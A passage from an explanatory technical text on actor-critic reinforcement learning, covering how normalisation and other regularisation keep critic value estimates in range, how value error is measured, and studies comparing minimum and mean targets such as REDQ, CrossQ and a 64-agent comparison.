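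Bu and colleagues also trained 32 pairs of agents on Walker2d, in which one agent had layer normalisation in its critic and the other did not. None of the normalised runs exploded, but 17 of the others did. In the 15 pairs where neither run exploded, the median return was 85 with normalisation and 252 without it. Both scores are poor for Walker2d, where TD3 earned over 4,500 after a million steps, and the comparison leaves out every pair in which the ordinary critic exploded. Even so, normalisation that prevents divergence can slow early learning, at least with the minimum target that all these agents used.

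## How network regularisation keeps value estimates in range

Network regularisation constrains the critic without changing the formula for its training target, whereas clipped double Q-learning changes that formula. Depending on the technique, regularisation limits how high the estimates can go, how steeply they can change between actions, or how long errors can build up.

### Layer normalisation

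For each state and action, a hidden layer produces d numbers, h₁ to h_d. Layer normalisation subtracts their mean m and divides by their standard deviation t:

zᵢ = (hᵢ − m) / t

The squares of the new numbers average 1, so they add up to d, and the list z has length √d whatever the input was. The usual activation function, ReLU, then sets negative numbers to zero, which can only shorten the list. If a linear output layer with weights w computes the value, then

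|Q(s, a)| = |w · relu(z)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖z‖ = ‖w‖ √d

The inequality holds because the dot product of two vectors never exceeds the product of their lengths. The limit does not depend on the action, so it also covers actions the agent has never tried. With d = 256, √d is 16, so a critic whose output weights have length 5 cannot produce an estimate above 80. To reach 100, the weights would need a length of at least 6.25.

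The limit can rise during training because the output weights can grow. Most implementations also multiply each zᵢ by a learned scale and add a learned offset, which can raise the limit further. The limit is also often well above the correct values. For example, a critic with a limit of 200 could correctly estimate the value of familiar actions at 50, but still estimate 200 for an unfamiliar action whose true value is also 50.

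In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023) used this bound to explain why RLPD is stable. RLPD is a version of SAC that learns from its own experience and an existing dataset in equal parts. They print the bound as ‖w‖, without the factor √d that standard layer normalisation requires, but their argument depends only on the limit being the same for every action. To illustrate the effect, they trained small networks with and without normalisation on points in a circle, each labelled with its distance from the centre. Outside the circle, the normalised network's predictions stayed bounded, while the ordinary network's grew without limit.

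*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* also tests RLPD on three tasks for a simulated hand: spinning a pen, opening a door and moving a ball. Removing layer normalisation lowered the average performance and made runs more variable. When the dataset was cut from 500 recorded trajectories to 22 human demonstrations, the agent still outperformed earlier methods with layer normalisation but made no progress on any of the three tasks without it. Narrow data forces a critic to extrapolate more, so this result fits the paper's explanation that layer normalisation limits extrapolation errors. The paper also reports that value estimates could diverge without layer normalisation, which fits the same explanation.

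An RLPD agent can also try an overrated action and learn from the result. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling* (2025) argues that without new experience, the bound does not control values outside the data well enough. Even with new experience, estimates can keep growing. In the paired Walker2d runs by Bu and colleagues, layer normalisation slowed early growth in 31 of 32 pairs, but the median growth rate on a logarithmic scale fell by only 24%. Some early growth is legitimate, because a new critic starts near zero.

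### Spectral normalisation and weight decay

Spectral normalisation limits a critic's slope by dividing a layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input. The normalised layer then never increases the distance between two inputs. The slope of a ReLU network is at most the product of its layers' largest stretches, so three layers that each stretch by up to 3 give a limit of 27. Normalising one layer lowers the limit to 9, and normalising all three lowers it to 1. *Towards Deeper Deep Reinforcement Learning with Spectral Normalization* (2021) applies the method to actor-critic agents, because limiting the critic's slope also limits the gradients that reach the actor.

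A slope limit of 1 is usually too strict. To produce values from 0 to 100, such a critic would need inputs at least 100 apart. True values can also change abruptly. Gogianu, Berariu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that in Pong, the same paddle movement can lose the point when the ball is close but hardly matter a moment earlier. They found that normalising every layer hurt performance, and *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) reports the same for DQN. Both papers recommend normalising only the layer or layers with the most weights. The remaining layers can then make the critic steeper again, and nothing limits how high its estimates can go.

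Spectrally normalising one layer raised DQN's median score on 54 Atari games from 119% to 178% of human performance when the agent trained with the Adam optimiser. The technique seems to work mainly by changing how the network trains, rather than by making it smoother. Gogianu and colleagues measured the slopes of the networks of 2,400 agents trained on simplified games and found that the normalised networks were often no smoother than the others. When they reproduced only the effect of spectral normalisation on the weight updates, without constraining the function, they recovered most of the improvement.

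Weight decay shrinks each weight by a small fraction at every update. This counteracts growth but sets no useful limit. With AdamW, a common optimiser, and a decay setting of 0.01, a weight that every update pushes in the same direction levels off only at about 100. An output layer with 256 such weights would have length 1,600, so its estimates could reach 25,600 even with layer normalisation. Stronger decay would lower this limit but would also pull correct estimates towards zero. In RLPD, weight decay performed worse than an ensemble of critics in every domain that Ball and colleagues compared.

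### Dropout with layer normalisation

Dropout switches off a random subset of a network's units at each evaluation, so the same critic gives slightly different values each time. It discourages the critic from relying on a few units but sets no limit on the values. *Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, by Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues, uses this variation in place of REDQ's ten critics to reduce computation. Its algorithm, DroQ, has two critics with dropout and layer normalisation, makes 20 updates per environment step and still learns from the lower of the two estimates.

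DroQ learned about as quickly as REDQ on four Gym MuJoCo tasks, with a fifth of the parameters and a third of the peak memory. On Humanoid, computation took about 1.0 seconds per environment step, compared with 2.4 for REDQ and 0.9 for SAC with the same number of updates. These savings are only relative to an ensemble, since DroQ still needs 20 updates per step.

Removing either dropout or layer normalisation made returns and value errors clearly worse on Ant and Humanoid, so layer normalisation alone was not enough at this replay ratio, even with the minimum target. Hiraoka and colleagues also tried evaluating a single dropout critic twice and taking the lower result, but returns fell. Two random evaluations of one network use the same weights and so share many errors. Taking the lower one therefore corrects overestimation less than taking the lower estimate from two separately trained critics.

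### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation rescales each feature across a training batch so that its squares average 1. The squared lengths of the feature vectors then average d, so if a linear output layer follows, the root mean square of the batch's estimates cannot exceed ‖w‖ √d. Layer normalisation gives the same limit for each estimate, but here the limit applies only to the batch as a whole, so the estimate for an unusual action can exceed it. Outside training, batch normalisation normally uses stored averages from earlier batches, and then even the limit on the batch no longer holds.

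During training, a critic also processes both stored actions and the actions the current actor chooses in the next states. If the rescaling is based only on stored actions, the actor's choices can fall outside the expected range. *CrossNorm* (Bhatt, Argus and colleagues, 2019) therefore computes the averages over both kinds of action together. This let DDPG learn without a target network, whereas ordinary DDPG without one failed on all four test tasks. On a fixed dataset, subtracting the shared mean was enough to prevent divergence.

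The two-state example of value divergence shows how this can work. The first state's feature is 1 and the second's is 2, so raising the first state's estimate raises the second's by twice as much. Subtracting the features' average of 1.5 leaves −0.5 and 0.5. Raising the first estimate now lowers the second by the same amount, so the gap between estimate and target shrinks instead of growing.

*CrossQ* (Bhatt, Palenicek and colleagues, 2019; final version 2024) applies the same idea to SAC. It passes current and next state-action pairs through wide critics in one batch and uses no target networks. CrossQ made one update per environment step, while REDQ and DroQ made 20, yet it matched or outperformed both on five of six tasks and eventually caught up with REDQ on Ant. Training it on Humanoid for 300,000 steps took 35 minutes, compared with 27 for SAC and 138 for REDQ. CrossQ diverged without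 batch normalisation, and with layer normalisation instead it was stable but learned more slowly. It still uses the minimum target.

Batch normalisation is sensitive to implementation details. When Bhatt and colleagues combined it with target networks in a variant of SAC, the agent learned nothing in half the environments. *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that batch normalisation also harmed C51, an agent for discrete actions, when the targets used stored averages. Using the current batch's averages instead reversed the harm and allowed stable training at replay ratios of up to 12.

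CrossQ also became less reliable on some tasks at higher replay ratios. Palenicek, Vogt and Peters (2025), in *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization*, found that CrossQ's weights grew much faster at five updates per environment step than at one. Doubling the weights before a batch normalisation layer does not change the critic's output, because the layer divides out the extra scale. Larger weights do slow learning, however, because an update of the same size turns a weight vector ten times as long only about a tenth as far.

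The extension by Palenicek and colleagues rescales the weights of the first two layers to length 1 after every update. It applies weight decay to the output layer, whose weights have no fixed limit and still control the scale of the values. It also restores the target network, but passes both kinds of input through each network together. On 25 control tasks, this agent made five updates per step and was competitive with BRO, a 2024 algorithm that makes ten updates per step and periodically resets its networks.

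### Resets

Full resets remove inflated estimates but don't change the process that produces them or limit how far they can grow before the next reset. In the earlier model of accumulating bias, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 regains 90% of its maximisation bias about 230 backups after a reset.

Palenicek and colleagues object that resets cause regular drops in performance and waste computation on relearning, and that researchers do not fully understand why they help. Preventing values from diverging cannot be the whole explanation. When Bu and colleagues periodically reset only the critic on HalfCheetah at a replay ratio of 16, the agents with resets were ahead after 60,000 steps in all six pairs, even though values had not diverged in the agents without resets.

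### Categorical critics

A categorical critic sets a hard limit on values. Instead of a single number, it outputs probabilities pᵢ for N fixed values zᵢ, spaced evenly from v_min to v_max. As *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the Q-value is their average:

Q(s, a) = Σ pᵢ zᵢ

The probabilities add up to 1, so the value estimate always lies between v_min and v_max, however large the network's weights become. The target is also a distribution over the same fixed values. To build it, the agent takes the next state's distribution, multiplies each value by the discount factor and adds the reward. It moves any result outside the range to the nearest end, as the formula in *XQCfD* (2026) shows. If a result falls between two fixed values, the agent splits its probability between them. With values spaced 1 apart, for example, a result of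 60.3 contributes 70% of its probability to 60 and 30% to 61.

The designer has to choose the range in advance. If it is too narrow, the critic cannot represent high returns, and if it is too wide, the cap does little to limit overestimation. The ceiling of 100 on DeepMind Control tasks is a natural choice, but Gym MuJoCo has no common ceiling. *XQC* (Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues, 2025) divides rewards by a running estimate of the standard deviation of returns to keep values inside a fixed range.

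Categorical critics also train with cross-entropy loss, which compares predicted and target probabilities. With squared error, the gradient at the critic's output grows in proportion to the error, which contributes to the divergence loop. Palenicek and colleagues prove that the cross-entropy gradient at the output never exceeds √2. They use this bound to derive a limit on the effective size of an update, assuming that the weights have a fixed length and that the network's output does not change too sharply with them. The limit slows the critic's response to an inflated target but does not lower the target.

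### Does regularisation remove maximisation bias?

These techniques can stop estimates from growing without limit and still leave the maximum of several noisy estimates too high on average. Suppose ten actions are each worth 40, the critic's errors are about 1 point, and estimates cannot exceed 100. That limit has no effect on the first target, but repeated backups can then raise the estimate to 100, which is 60 too high.

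Regularisation can reduce maximisation bias only by making the errors in the value estimates smaller or more alike across actions. These two changes affect the choice between the mean and the minimum of two critics differently. The table shows the average error in a single target, before discounting, when the critics are independent and the agent picks whichever of ten equally good actions has the highest mean or the highest minimum.

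| Errors of each critic | Mean target | Minimum target |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 1, independent across actions | +1.09 | +0.67 |
| Standard deviation 0.5, independent across actions | +0.54 | +0.34 |
| Standard deviation 1, identical for all ten actions | 0 | −0.56 |

Halving the errors halves the bias of both targets, so the minimum is still more accurate than the mean. However, the mean with halved errors is more accurate than the minimum with the original errors, so regularisation could make up for dropping the minimum by reducing the errors. Even then, an overestimate of 0.54 per target can accumulate to about 54 at a discount factor of 0.99.

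If each critic misjudges all ten actions by the same amount, its errors do not change which action is chosen, and the mean of the critics' estimates is correct on average. The minimum is too low because it still subtracts for disagreement between the critics. The mean is therefore the better target when regularisation evens out errors across actions.

Limiting the critic's slope helps keep value estimates in range because it restricts how much the error can change between similar actions. It also limits how much estimated value an actor can gain from a small step towards an overrated action. Layer normalisation does not guarantee a limit on the slope, because when a layer's raw outputs are nearly equal, dividing by their small standard deviation magnifies the differences between actions.

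The DroQ ablations support the first route, since dropout and layer normalisation together reduced value errors while the target still used the minimum of the critics' estimates. But they do not show how much of that reduction came from lower maximisation bias.

A cap acts only on values that reach it, so values below it can still be overestimated. *D2 Actor Critic* argues that the bias can affect whole regions of the predicted distribution, and it keeps the minimum for its categorical critics. The argument is plausible, but by itself it does not show that a capped critic needs the minimum.

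RLPD provides evidence that some normalised critics do better without the minimum. Its targets can use the lower estimate from two randomly drawn critics or the estimate from just one. A single random critic gives the same target on average as the mean of the whole ensemble, but with more noise. On two of the three hardest tasks, a large maze and humanoid walking from camera images, Ball and colleagues found that the minimum hurt performance and that using one critic restored it. Any remaining overestimation was apparently less harmful than the pessimism. However, RLPD had existing data and trained its actor on the average of ten critics, so the result may not carry over to an agent with two critics that starts without data.

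Regularised agents can also perform well without especially accurate value estimates. CrossQ often had a larger value bias than REDQ but matched or exceeded its returns, and Bhatt and colleagues found no simple relationship between bias and returns. Regularisation may help partly by making optimisation easier. Palenicek and colleagues compared 12 critic designs on the dog-trotting task and found higher returns when the training loss had more even curvature across directions. Batch normalisation, weight normalisation and the cross-entropy loss each made the curvature more even.

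Two papers on extending CrossQ disagree about whether value errors caused its failures at high replay ratios. In *Scaling CrossQ with Weight Normalization*, Palenicek, Vogt and Peters (2025) link poor performance to fluctuating and exploding value bias. Their fuller paper concludes that value bias did not cause the failures. In its tests, CrossQ learned unreliably on the dog-standing task at five updates per step, although its value bias varied little between states and actions. The paper uses this variation to measure accuracy because a constant bias does no harm.

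## Measuring how wrong a value estimate is

The dispute over CrossQ turns partly on how one measures a critic's error. For a single state and action, the error is the critic's estimate minus the true value under the current policy π:

Δ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Q^π(s, a)

Researchers summarise these errors in several ways. Value bias is their average over many state-action pairs. The mean absolute error averages their sizes, ignoring their signs. The spread is their standard deviation, which is zero if the critic is wrong by the same amount everywhere. Researchers can also check whether the critic ranks the actions in a state correctly, since the ranking determines what the agent does.

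These measures can disagree. Suppose a state has two actions, worth 10 and 9:

| Estimates | Bias | Mean absolute error | Spread | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 29 | +20 | 20 | 0 | Right |
| 11 and 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Right |
| 9 and 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Wrong |

Overestimating both actions by 20 is by far the largest error, but it leaves the choice unchanged. In the last row, errors of −1 and +1 average to zero but reverse the choice. The last two rows have the same bias, absolute error and spread, so we can't tell from those measures whether the ranking is right.

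Variation in the error across states also matters, though less directly. If a critic's estimates are 5 too high for every action in one state and 5 too low for every action in another, it still ranks the actions within each state correctly. But if one action in an earlier state leads to the first state and another leads to the second, bootstrapping with a discount factor of 0.99 overstates the value of the first action relative to the second by 9.9.

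The square of the root-mean-square error is the sum of the squares of bias and spread, so a large reduction in bias can leave most of the error. *MINT* (2026) proposes a way to build targets from several steps of reward and compares them with those of an older method, Retrace. Bias was lower with MINT by a factor of between 2.1 and 13.8, but the root-mean-square error was lower by a factor of only 1.04 to 2.96.

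### Estimating the true value

Nobody can look up the true value of an action in a robot simulation, but one can estimate it by letting the agent act:

1. Sample a set of states, with an action for each, usually the one the current policy picks.
2. From each state, take that action and then follow the current policy without further training.
3. Add up the rewards, discounting later ones. If the policy or the environment is random, repeat this and average the totals.
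4. Subtract the result from the critic's output.

If five such rollouts return 38, 43, 41, 36 and 42, the estimated true value is 40, and a critic that outputs 60 is 20 too high.

The number of rollouts per state matters more when measuring the spread of a critic's errors than when measuring their average, the bias. Suppose a critic is exactly right, but returns from the same state and action vary with a standard deviation of 10. Over many states, the noise averages out and the measured bias will be close to zero. The measured spread will be 10 with one rollout per state, 4.5 with five and 1 with a hundred, although the real spread is zero. For this reason, *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) averages several continuations from the same state to distinguish a critic that matches the state's value from one that has merely fitted a single return.

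In the TD3 tests, Fujimoto and colleagues compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the average return from 1,000 episodes that started from states in the replay buffer. That many episodes give a fairly precise estimate of bias. If returns have a standard deviation of 50, for example, their average has a standard error of about 1.6. But comparing two averages cannot measure the absolute error or the spread of the errors.

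Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024) trained 64 versions of SAC in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*. They defined the error for each state and action, estimated the true value from five rollouts, and then summarised the error over many runs, so errors could also cancel between runs. On most of their MetaWorld tasks, the successful runs formed two mirrored clusters, one with estimates that were too high and one with estimates too low. An average over both clusters could be near zero even if hardly any run had an accurate critic.

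In *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning*, which introduced REDQ, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) ran test episodes with the current policy and recorded the error at every state-action pair. They reported both the average and the spread of these errors, and argued that the spread is just as important. Because returns change greatly during training, they also divided each error by the absolute value of the policy's average return. A bias of 5 becomes 0.1 if the average return is 50, and 1 if it is 5. This makes different stages of training easier to compare, but the ratio becomes unstable when the average return is near zero. It can also fall because the policy has improved, even if the critic's error hasn't changed.

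### What REDQ's measurements showed

Chen and colleagues compared three agents at a replay ratio of 20. REDQ combines an ensemble with a minimum. The second agent, which they call AVG, trains an ensemble and uses the mean of all its estimates in the target. The third is SAC with its usual minimum of two critics.

On all four Gym MuJoCo tasks tested, REDQ earned much higher returns than SAC and AVG and had much less spread in its bias. Its average bias was slightly negative and nearly constant for most of training. But AVG's average bias was slightly closer to zero on Ant, and SAC's was slightly closer on Humanoid, so anyone judging by average bias alone would have picked the wrong agent on those two tasks.

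SAC's average bias fluctuated during training, and its errors varied widely across states and random seeds. AVG did significantly better than SAC on Ant and Humanoid, and its returns rose faster once the spread of its errors had fallen. On these tasks, a larger ensemble without a minimum was therefore more useful than SAC's minimum over a smaller ensemble.

Further tests on Ant varied REDQ's components separately. Taking the minimum over more critics lowered the average bias, until underestimation was large enough to harm learning. Taking it over two critics gave the best overall performance. With that number fixed at two, training more critics generally reduced the spread and raised returns, and even five critics helped a great deal. As the replay ratio rose from 1 to 20, REDQ's errors barely changed, whereas SAC's bias and spread both grew. SAC's returns improved slightly at ratios of 5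 and 10, then fell sharply at 20.

Similar bias and spread do not guarantee similar returns. One variant of REDQ averages the minimums of all 45 possible pairs of critics instead of drawing one pair at random. Its bias and spread were similar to REDQ's, but its returns on Ant were much lower. Chen and colleagues suggest that the random draw may reduce overfitting early in training or improve exploration, neither of which the value error measures.

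The comparison with AVG directly tests the minimum against the mean, and the minimum performed clearly better. However, the comparison used ordinary critics without normalisation and 20 updates per step, conditions that favour value divergence, so it doesn't show how the mean would perform with regularised critics.

### How a measurement can mislead

Rollout returns for SAC must include the same entropy bonuses as the critic's estimates, or the mismatch can be large. A common setting keeps the policy's entropy near minus the number of action dimensions (the entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative). The simulated dog has 38 action dimensions, so a temperature of 0.01 makes the average bonus about −0.38 per step. The critic's estimates include bonuses from the next step onwards, which add up to about −37.6 at a discount factor of 0.99. If the rollouts left them out, a perfectly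 accurate SAC critic would seem to underestimate by almost 38 points, on a task where true values cannot exceed 100.

REDQ's target includes the entropy term, but Chen and colleagues define the true value as the standard discounted return. Some of REDQ's small negative bias may therefore come from this mismatch rather than from the minimum in its target. All the agents they compare build on SAC, so the differences in bias between agents are more reliable than each agent's measured bias.

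Rollouts that stop too early make a critic's estimates look too high. At a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 200 steps away still has a weight of 0.99²⁰⁰, or 0.13. If an agent earns 0.8 at every step, the true value is 80, but a 200-step rollout adds up to only 69.3, so an accurate critic appears to be 10.7 too high. The same problem affects states near the end of a longer test episode. If one measures the error at every step of a 1,000-step episode and stops counting rewards at the end, the returns are about 10% too low on average, which would add 7.9 points of false overestimation for this agent. This problem arises only if the task continues after the rollout stops, because an episode that really ends, such as when a robot falls, has no further rewards to count.

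Two studies can also report different biases because they measure from different states. The replay buffer contains states that older, worse policies reached, while test episodes contain only those that the current policy visits. Suppose a critic is accurate for a running robot but overestimates the value of lying on the ground by 30. If the robot has fallen in half of the buffer's states, the average bias is +15 over the buffer but close to zero over the test episodes of an agent that no longer falls. Both figures are correct, but the buffer average is more relevant to the targets the critic trains on, and the test average to the states where the agent now acts.

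### Substitutes for true error

Average Q-values are easy to record, but they don't measure error unless they are compared with the true values. Suppose one agent has an average estimate of 40 and a true average of 30, while a better agent has an average estimate of 70 and a true average of 80. The first agent overestimates and the second underestimates, even though the first agent's estimates are lower. *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* has this weakness because its evidence for underestimation relies on average Q-values. Q-values alone prove an error only when they exceed a known upper bound on the true value.

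Temporal-difference error, the gap between an estimate and its bootstrapped target, is another tempting substitute, since training computes it anyway. Its average over possible next states is called the Bellman error. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, explain why it is a poor guide to accuracy. It depends on the value errors in two successive states:

Bellman error = Δ(s, a) − γ E[ Δ(s′, a′) ]

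When the value estimates for successive states are wrong in the same direction, their errors largely cancel in the Bellman error. If every estimate is 20 too high, the Bellman error at a discount factor of 0.99 is 20 − 19.8 = 0.2. If the errors are instead +1 or −1 at random, its expected size is about 1. The critic that is wrong by 20 therefore has a Bellman error one fifth the size of that of the critic that is wrong by 1. At this discount factor, an average absolute Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average absolute value error of anything from about 0.5 to 100.

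Missing data makes this worse. Suppose all rewards are zero, so all true values are zero, and the data contain a single transition from one state to another. With a discount factor of 0.99, a critic that values the first state at 99 and the second at 100 fits that transition perfectly, because 0.99 × 100 = 99. The data don't include what follows the second state, so they can't be used to detect the error.

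Fujimoto and colleagues found the same problem in standard benchmarks. They trained networks to estimate the value of fixed policies, using a million transitions from each policy. Minimising the Bellman error directly gave the lowest Bellman error but a higher value error than the usual method with a target network. With data from other policies, the direct method reached a Bellman error near zero while its value error remained large. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) describes a similar case in which a critic soon fitted its bootstrapped target almost perfectly while the policy's training was still unstable. The target was easy to predict because it contained the critic's own earlier estimate.

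### Removing the deduction on a bus line

Testing a change to the target is more informative when researchers compare the value estimates with actual returns. *QSIM* (2026) did this with teams of agents in a StarCraft benchmark, after replacing the maximum in the target with an average weighted towards similar actions. The standard method, QMIX, built up a large positive bias, while the new target kept the estimates closer to the returns.

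In *Robust-Ensemble Soft Actor-Critic (RE-SAC)*, Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026) compared the mean and the minimum directly. Their agent decides how long each bus on a simulated 22-stop line should wait so that buses do not bunch together. Passenger arrivals and traffic are random, so returns are noisy even in familiar states.

With more than two critics, the minimum is still the mean less a deduction, D, so the errors obey a simple identity:

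error of minimum = error of mean − D

Removing the deduction always raises the target for a given set of estimates, but doesn't always make it more accurate. If D is 6 and the mean is 1 too high, the minimum is 5 too low, so switching to the mean reduces the error from 5 to 1. If the mean is 6 too high, the minimum is exactly right, and switching raises the error from 0 to 6. The identity applies only to a single target, and the policy and its data also change as training continues, so only a measurement can show which case applies.

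Zhang and colleagues trained ten critics and changed only the target, from the minimum of all ten estimates to their mean. The actor followed the minimum in both versions. The value bias averaged −673.5 with the minimum and +16.3 with the mean, and the critic was more accurate with the mean in each of the three training runs. Total reward on new test days rose by 32,830 on average, with a standard error of 4,177. For scale, most agents in the paper's other bus experiments had total rewards between about −430,000 and −600,000.

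In this setting, the minimum was clearly too pessimistic, and the mean was only slightly too high. But the minimum of ten estimates is much more pessimistic than the minimum of two. Zhang and colleagues used a single simulator and three seeds, and reported the signed bias without its spread. They also caution that the experiment does not prove that the smaller bias caused the higher reward.

Another of their tests shows that higher values do not by themselves improve a policy. The full RE-SAC method adds to the target a bonus that depends on the size of the critic's weights, and removing this bonus improved the reward in all three runs. A constant bonus b per step raises a value by up to 99b at a discount factor of 0.99, and by less for actions that end the episode sooner, so it can change which action looks best. The critic could fit the raised targets and still be far from the task's true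 values.

On Gym MuJoCo tasks, Zhang and colleagues varied the target between the minimum of the ensemble and each critic's own estimate. The minimum gave a return of 14,045 on Ant and only 4,199 on HalfCheetah. When each critic used its own estimate, the agents failed completely on Ant but reached 16,609 on HalfCheetah. The 2018 ablations of TD3 showed the same contrast between these two tasks.

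Zhang and colleagues did not measure true value error in that comparison. Their related error analysis first rescales each agent's estimates to have the same mean and standard deviation as the returns, then picks the most accurate critic for each state after the fact. Rescaling removes any constant bias, so a critic that is 20 too high everywhere gets the same score as a perfect one. They therefore describe the result as a measure of what the ensemble could represent, not of its accuracy. The measure also predicted returns poorly. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, an early version of RE-SAC had the lowest error of all the agents analysed, but in its single run it had a lower return than SAC, TD3 and the two other baselines.

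### When true values are unavailable

In *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a person watches a robot arm learn and takes over when it goes wrong. The reward comes only with success, so ordinary training also credits the mistakes that made the person step in. A physical robot cannot be reset to exactly the same state a hundred times, so the study used the return of each recorded attempt as a rough reference for the value estimates.

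PACT uses each human takeover to test whether the critic ranks actions correctly, which does not require knowing their true values. If the person's judgement is sound, the critic should value the person's correction above the action the robot would have taken. When it does not, PACT lowers the targets for the faulty stretch before the takeover by an amount based on the difference between the two values. It also trains the actor to imitate the corrections.

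The table compares PACT with the method it extends, HIL-SERL. Bias is the critic's estimate minus the recorded return, averaged over the faulty stretches.

| Task | HIL-SERL bias | PACT bias | HIL-SERL success | PACT success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a handle | +0.029 | −0.042 | 85% | 95% |
| Insert a block | +0.114 | −0.061 | 73% | 90% |
| Pick up an object | +0.019 | −0.107 | 67% | 95% |
| Pick and place | +0.054 | −0.146 | 55% | 70% |
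| Move a part between pegs | +0.060 | −0.152 | 10% | 62.5% |

PACT's bias is larger in magnitude on four of the five tasks, yet its success rate is higher on all five. Lowering the value of actions that led to a mistake can improve the ranking of actions even if the new values are too low. Part of the gain comes from the imitation, but on the insertion task, success after 30 minutes fell from 90% to 60% without the correction to the critic and only to 80% without the imitation.

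The reference is probably too high. Liu and colleagues measured bias only on attempts that succeeded after a person had helped, and the robot alone would have failed some of them. HIL-SERL therefore probably overestimates by more than the table shows, and some of PACT's apparent underestimation may not be real. Both agents used layer normalisation and the minimum of two critics, which means an agent that uses these methods can still overvalue actions, at least on stretches that the researchers chose because they went badly.

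## Sixty-four agents compared: clipping against general regularisation

Most of the tests described so far changed one or two parts of a single algorithm, but a 2024 study by Nauman and colleagues combined three families of techniques in every possible way. Some of its agents therefore had both clipping and layer normalisation, some had only one, and some had neither. The team concluded that general regularisation raised returns more than methods designed for reinforcement learning did, and lowered overestimation more than methods built to prevent it. They called this a bitter lesson, after a 2019 essay in which Richard Sutton argued that general methods tend to beat those that rely on specialist knowledge.

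### The design

All the agents were versions of SAC. Each used one option from every row of this table:

| Family | Problem it addresses | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Critic methods | Overestimation | Clipping, TOP, GPL, none |
| Network methods | Overfitting | Layer normalisation, spectral normalisation, weight decay, none |
| Plasticity methods | Gradual loss of the ability to learn | Resets, CReLU, SAM, none |

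TOP and GPL adjust the degree of pessimism during training. CReLU (concatenated ReLU) passes on both the positive and negative parts of each unit's signal, so a unit with a negative input still contributes. SAM (sharpness-aware minimisation) computes each gradient at nearby weights where the training error is higher, which steers training away from narrow minima.

Choosing one of four options from each of three families gives 64 designs. Nauman and colleagues trained each design on 14 tasks, at replay ratios of 2 and 16, with ten seeds each, for a total of 17,920 runs. Seven tasks came from the DeepMind Control Suite: acrobot swing-up, hopper-hop, quadruped running, humanoid walking and running, and dog trotting and running. The other seven were MetaWorld tasks, such as hammering, sweeping and pushing a coffee cup.

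The critics had two hidden layers of 256 units. Layer normalisation was applied to both hidden layers, spectral normalisation only to the last hidden layer, and weight decay to every layer. The actor had none of the three. Each technique was used with the settings from the paper that introduced it, so a poor result may mean that those settings did not suit the new tasks.

The choice of tasks may also have put clipping at a disadvantage. Nauman and colleagues picked tasks that a reference version of SAC with a high replay ratio did not easily solve, which left room for improvement. But SAC normally uses clipping, and tasks on which a clipped agent struggles are more likely than average to be ones where clipping does harm.

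### What "no critic regularisation" computes

Nauman and colleagues do not say explicitly what using no critic method means. It could mean a single critic or the mean of two, and a single critic overestimates more.

The option without pessimism more likely uses the mean of the critics. The study describes pessimism with the general target μ − βσ, which reduces to the mean when the pessimism is removed. Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2024), who introduced the algorithm BRO in *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic*, call the earlier study's approach "non-pessimistic" and average the critics in their own version. The option also differs from ordinary SAC, because the first version of the 64-agent paper by Nauman and colleagues codes "vanilla SAC" as clipping with no network or plasticity method. The paper's basic training equations show only one critic, but they also leave out clipping, so they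 don't show whether the option uses one critic or the mean.

The comparison between clipping and no critic method therefore most likely compares the minimum of the critics' estimates with their mean. It is unclear whether the actor also used the mean, so a difference in returns could reflect bolder exploration as well as better targets.

TOP falls between the two. The study lists TOP's pessimism values as 0 and 1, which under the study's definition are the mean and the minimum. A good result for TOP could therefore come from the episodes in which it used the mean.

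### What the averages can hide

Nauman and colleagues summarise the results at three levels:

- **One technique.** The score for layer normalisation is the average over all its combinations with four critic methods and four plasticity methods. That is 16 designs, or 160 runs per task at each replay ratio. (A figure caption gives 640, which is the number of runs for all 64 designs.)
- **A pair of techniques.** The score for layer normalisation with resets is the average over the four critic methods, or 40 runs per task.
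- **One complete design.** This score is averaged only over tasks and seeds.

Averaging a technique's effect over the other techniques it is combined with shows whether it is useful in general, but can hide interactions. Suppose clipping adds 150 points to agents without a network method and subtracts 50 points from agents with any of the three network methods. Its average effect is (150 − 50 − 50 − 50) / 4 = 0, although it changes every agent's score.

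The average for clipping covers 16 designs, of which 12 have a network method and 15 have at least one technique from another family. The average for no critic method has the same mix, so comparing the two mainly shows how clipping affects agents that are already regularised. This is close to the question of whether regularised critics still need the minimum, but only four of the 16 designs in each average use layer normalisation. The main plots of pairs don't show how clipping affects those designs, because they average over the critic methods. The best evidence on whether clipping helps a layer-normalised critic comes from the results for complete designs and the analyses of individual tasks.

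Most scores are interquartile means, which discard the lowest and highest quarters of the results and average the rest. If eight of ten runs score 800 and two score 0, the ordinary mean is 640 but the interquartile mean is 800. An agent that fails in one run out of five can therefore score as well as one that never fails. If the minimum mainly protects against occasional failures, this measure would understate its value.

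### Returns

On both suites, agents did better on average without a critic method, especially if they already had layer normalisation or resets. In the plots of complete designs, most combinations without a critic method did consistently well. GPL was the least reliable critic method on both suites. TOP was an exception, performing well on DeepMind Control.

*Sample-efficient actor-critic algorithms in reinforcement learning* (Nauman, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes the 64-agent study, suggests that GPL may have performed poorly because it adjusts its pessimism on the same data that trains its critics, and so may overfit. The thesis proposes adjusting pessimism on held-out transitions instead. The 64-agent study did not test whether GPL's use of training data caused its poor results.

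The other two families produced larger gains, but their ranking depended on the suite:

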